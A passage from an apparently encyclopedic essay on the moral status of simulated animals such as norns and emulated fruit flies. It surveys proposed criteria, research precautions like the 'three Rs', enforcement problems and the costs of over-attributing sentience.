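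Block's look-up table raises the same problem in an extreme form. If a table of responses could reproduce everything a dog does, ethical behaviourism would have us treat the table as well as we treat a dog. Danaher could accept this because no such table will ever exist. Simpler imitations are a more practical concern. If whimpering is enough to entitle a virtual pet to some protection, companies that want players to keep paying for the pet's care have a reason to make it whimper.

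Gualeni (2020), in *Artificial Beings Worthy of Moral Consideration in Virtual Environments*, suggests another criterion that does not require proof of feeling. Under this criterion, a being deserves moral consideration if it somehow expresses an interest in continuing to exist, with or without a physical body. Gualeni has generally intelligent characters in mind, and excludes devices such as electric wheelchairs because they cannot form goals of their own. A norn looks for food and usually dies if it finds none. Like the previous criteria, this one leaves open whether such behaviour expresses an interest in surviving or only appears to.

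### Precautions for virtual laboratories

Researchers who run simulated animals have to decide how to treat them before anyone answers these questions. In 2014 Anders Sandberg, who studies the ethics of brain emulation, proposed that researchers assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then get the same care as a laboratory mouse. One advantage is that researchers already know a good deal about what is bad for mice.

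The proposal gives less guidance about the simulated animals that exist now. A norn has no original animal to compare it with. The simulated flies of 2026 do, but they leave out so much of a living fly that it is unclear whether they count as emulations. Even if they did, the proposal might change very little. British law requires a licence for experiments on living vertebrates and cephalopods, as Bostrom (2018) notes in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, but not for experiments on fruit flies.

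Bostrom suggests adapting the "three Rs" of animal research to some digital creatures. Replacement means using a method that needs no animals, reduction means using fewer of them, and refinement means causing less distress. Minnick and colleagues trained 20 simulated flies to avoid a smell. In that experiment, replacement might mean testing the learning rule on an isolated circuit, reduction might mean simulating 10 flies, and refinement might mean using the weakest reinforcement signal that still produced learning. Researchers could also restore each fly from a copy saved before training, which would remove the learned aversion but would not undo any suffering that had already happened.

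Bostrom answers those who think such precautions are premature with the example of two pest exterminators who are about to fill a sealed building with poison gas. One thinks he has heard knocking inside. The other replies that since he isn't certain, they should go ahead, but uncertainty is a poor reason to skip an easy check.

Rules would still need enforcement. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter an emulation. Extending animal welfare law might not help much, because the main American statute excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and some scholars think the authorities enforce it poorly. Human-like emulations might earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, but a simulated dog could not sign a contract. Chomanski suggests letting other people sue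 on its behalf and keep some of the damages. This would encourage them to look for abuse, but it would also give them a financial reason to want abuse to happen.

Another option is to avoid making beings whose moral status is unclear. In *Are we ready for a multispecies Westworld?*, Sebo and Bossert (2023) argue that this would be ideal, and that people should err on the side of granting standing to any such beings they do make. They discuss robot dolphins that could replace captive ones in marine parks. They think today's artificial animals almost certainly feel nothing, but that future ones may be harder to judge. They consider entertainment too small a benefit to justify much risk.

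### The cost of granting too much

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) examines Birch's general framework for such decisions. Birch calls a creature a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and we know enough about it to identify what might harm it. He argues that we should take precautions for candidates in proportion to the risk, and he counts all adult insects as candidates. For a simulated fly, the second condition may be as hard to meet as the first. Minnick's flies have no needs and cannot be injured, so it is hard to say what could be bad for them apart from the reinforcement signal.

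Birch argues that wrongly denying sentience tends to do more harm than wrongly granting it. He describes Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors kept a tube in her airway for months without sedation because they wrongly believed she was unconscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that caution can favour either granting or denying sentience. If a runaway trolley will hit either a neighbour or a colony of ten million ants, saving the ants is not obviously the cautious choice. Restricting people's actions because of a speculative harm also reduces their freedom.

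Large numbers make the problem worse. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹. If each can feel even a millionth as much pleasure and pain as a person, and moral concern is proportional to that capacity, then insects together matter as much as

10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³ people,

which is more than a thousand times the human population. Software can multiply much faster than insects. Suppose that a company runs 10 billion copies of a simulated fly, and that there is a 1% chance that they feel as much as living insects do. By the same arithmetic, their expected importance is

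10¹⁰ × 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 100 people.

The company could double this figure by buying more computers. Some readers will conclude that running so many flies would be a serious moral matter, and others that the arithmetic must be wrong. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong do not choose between these responses in the case of insects.

Some precautions don't require such a calculation. Tomasik suggests that virtual pets should faint before a player can punish them too much, which would cost a game's publisher very little. Banning experiments on simulated flies would have greater drawbacks, and it might harm living animals if researchers used them instead.
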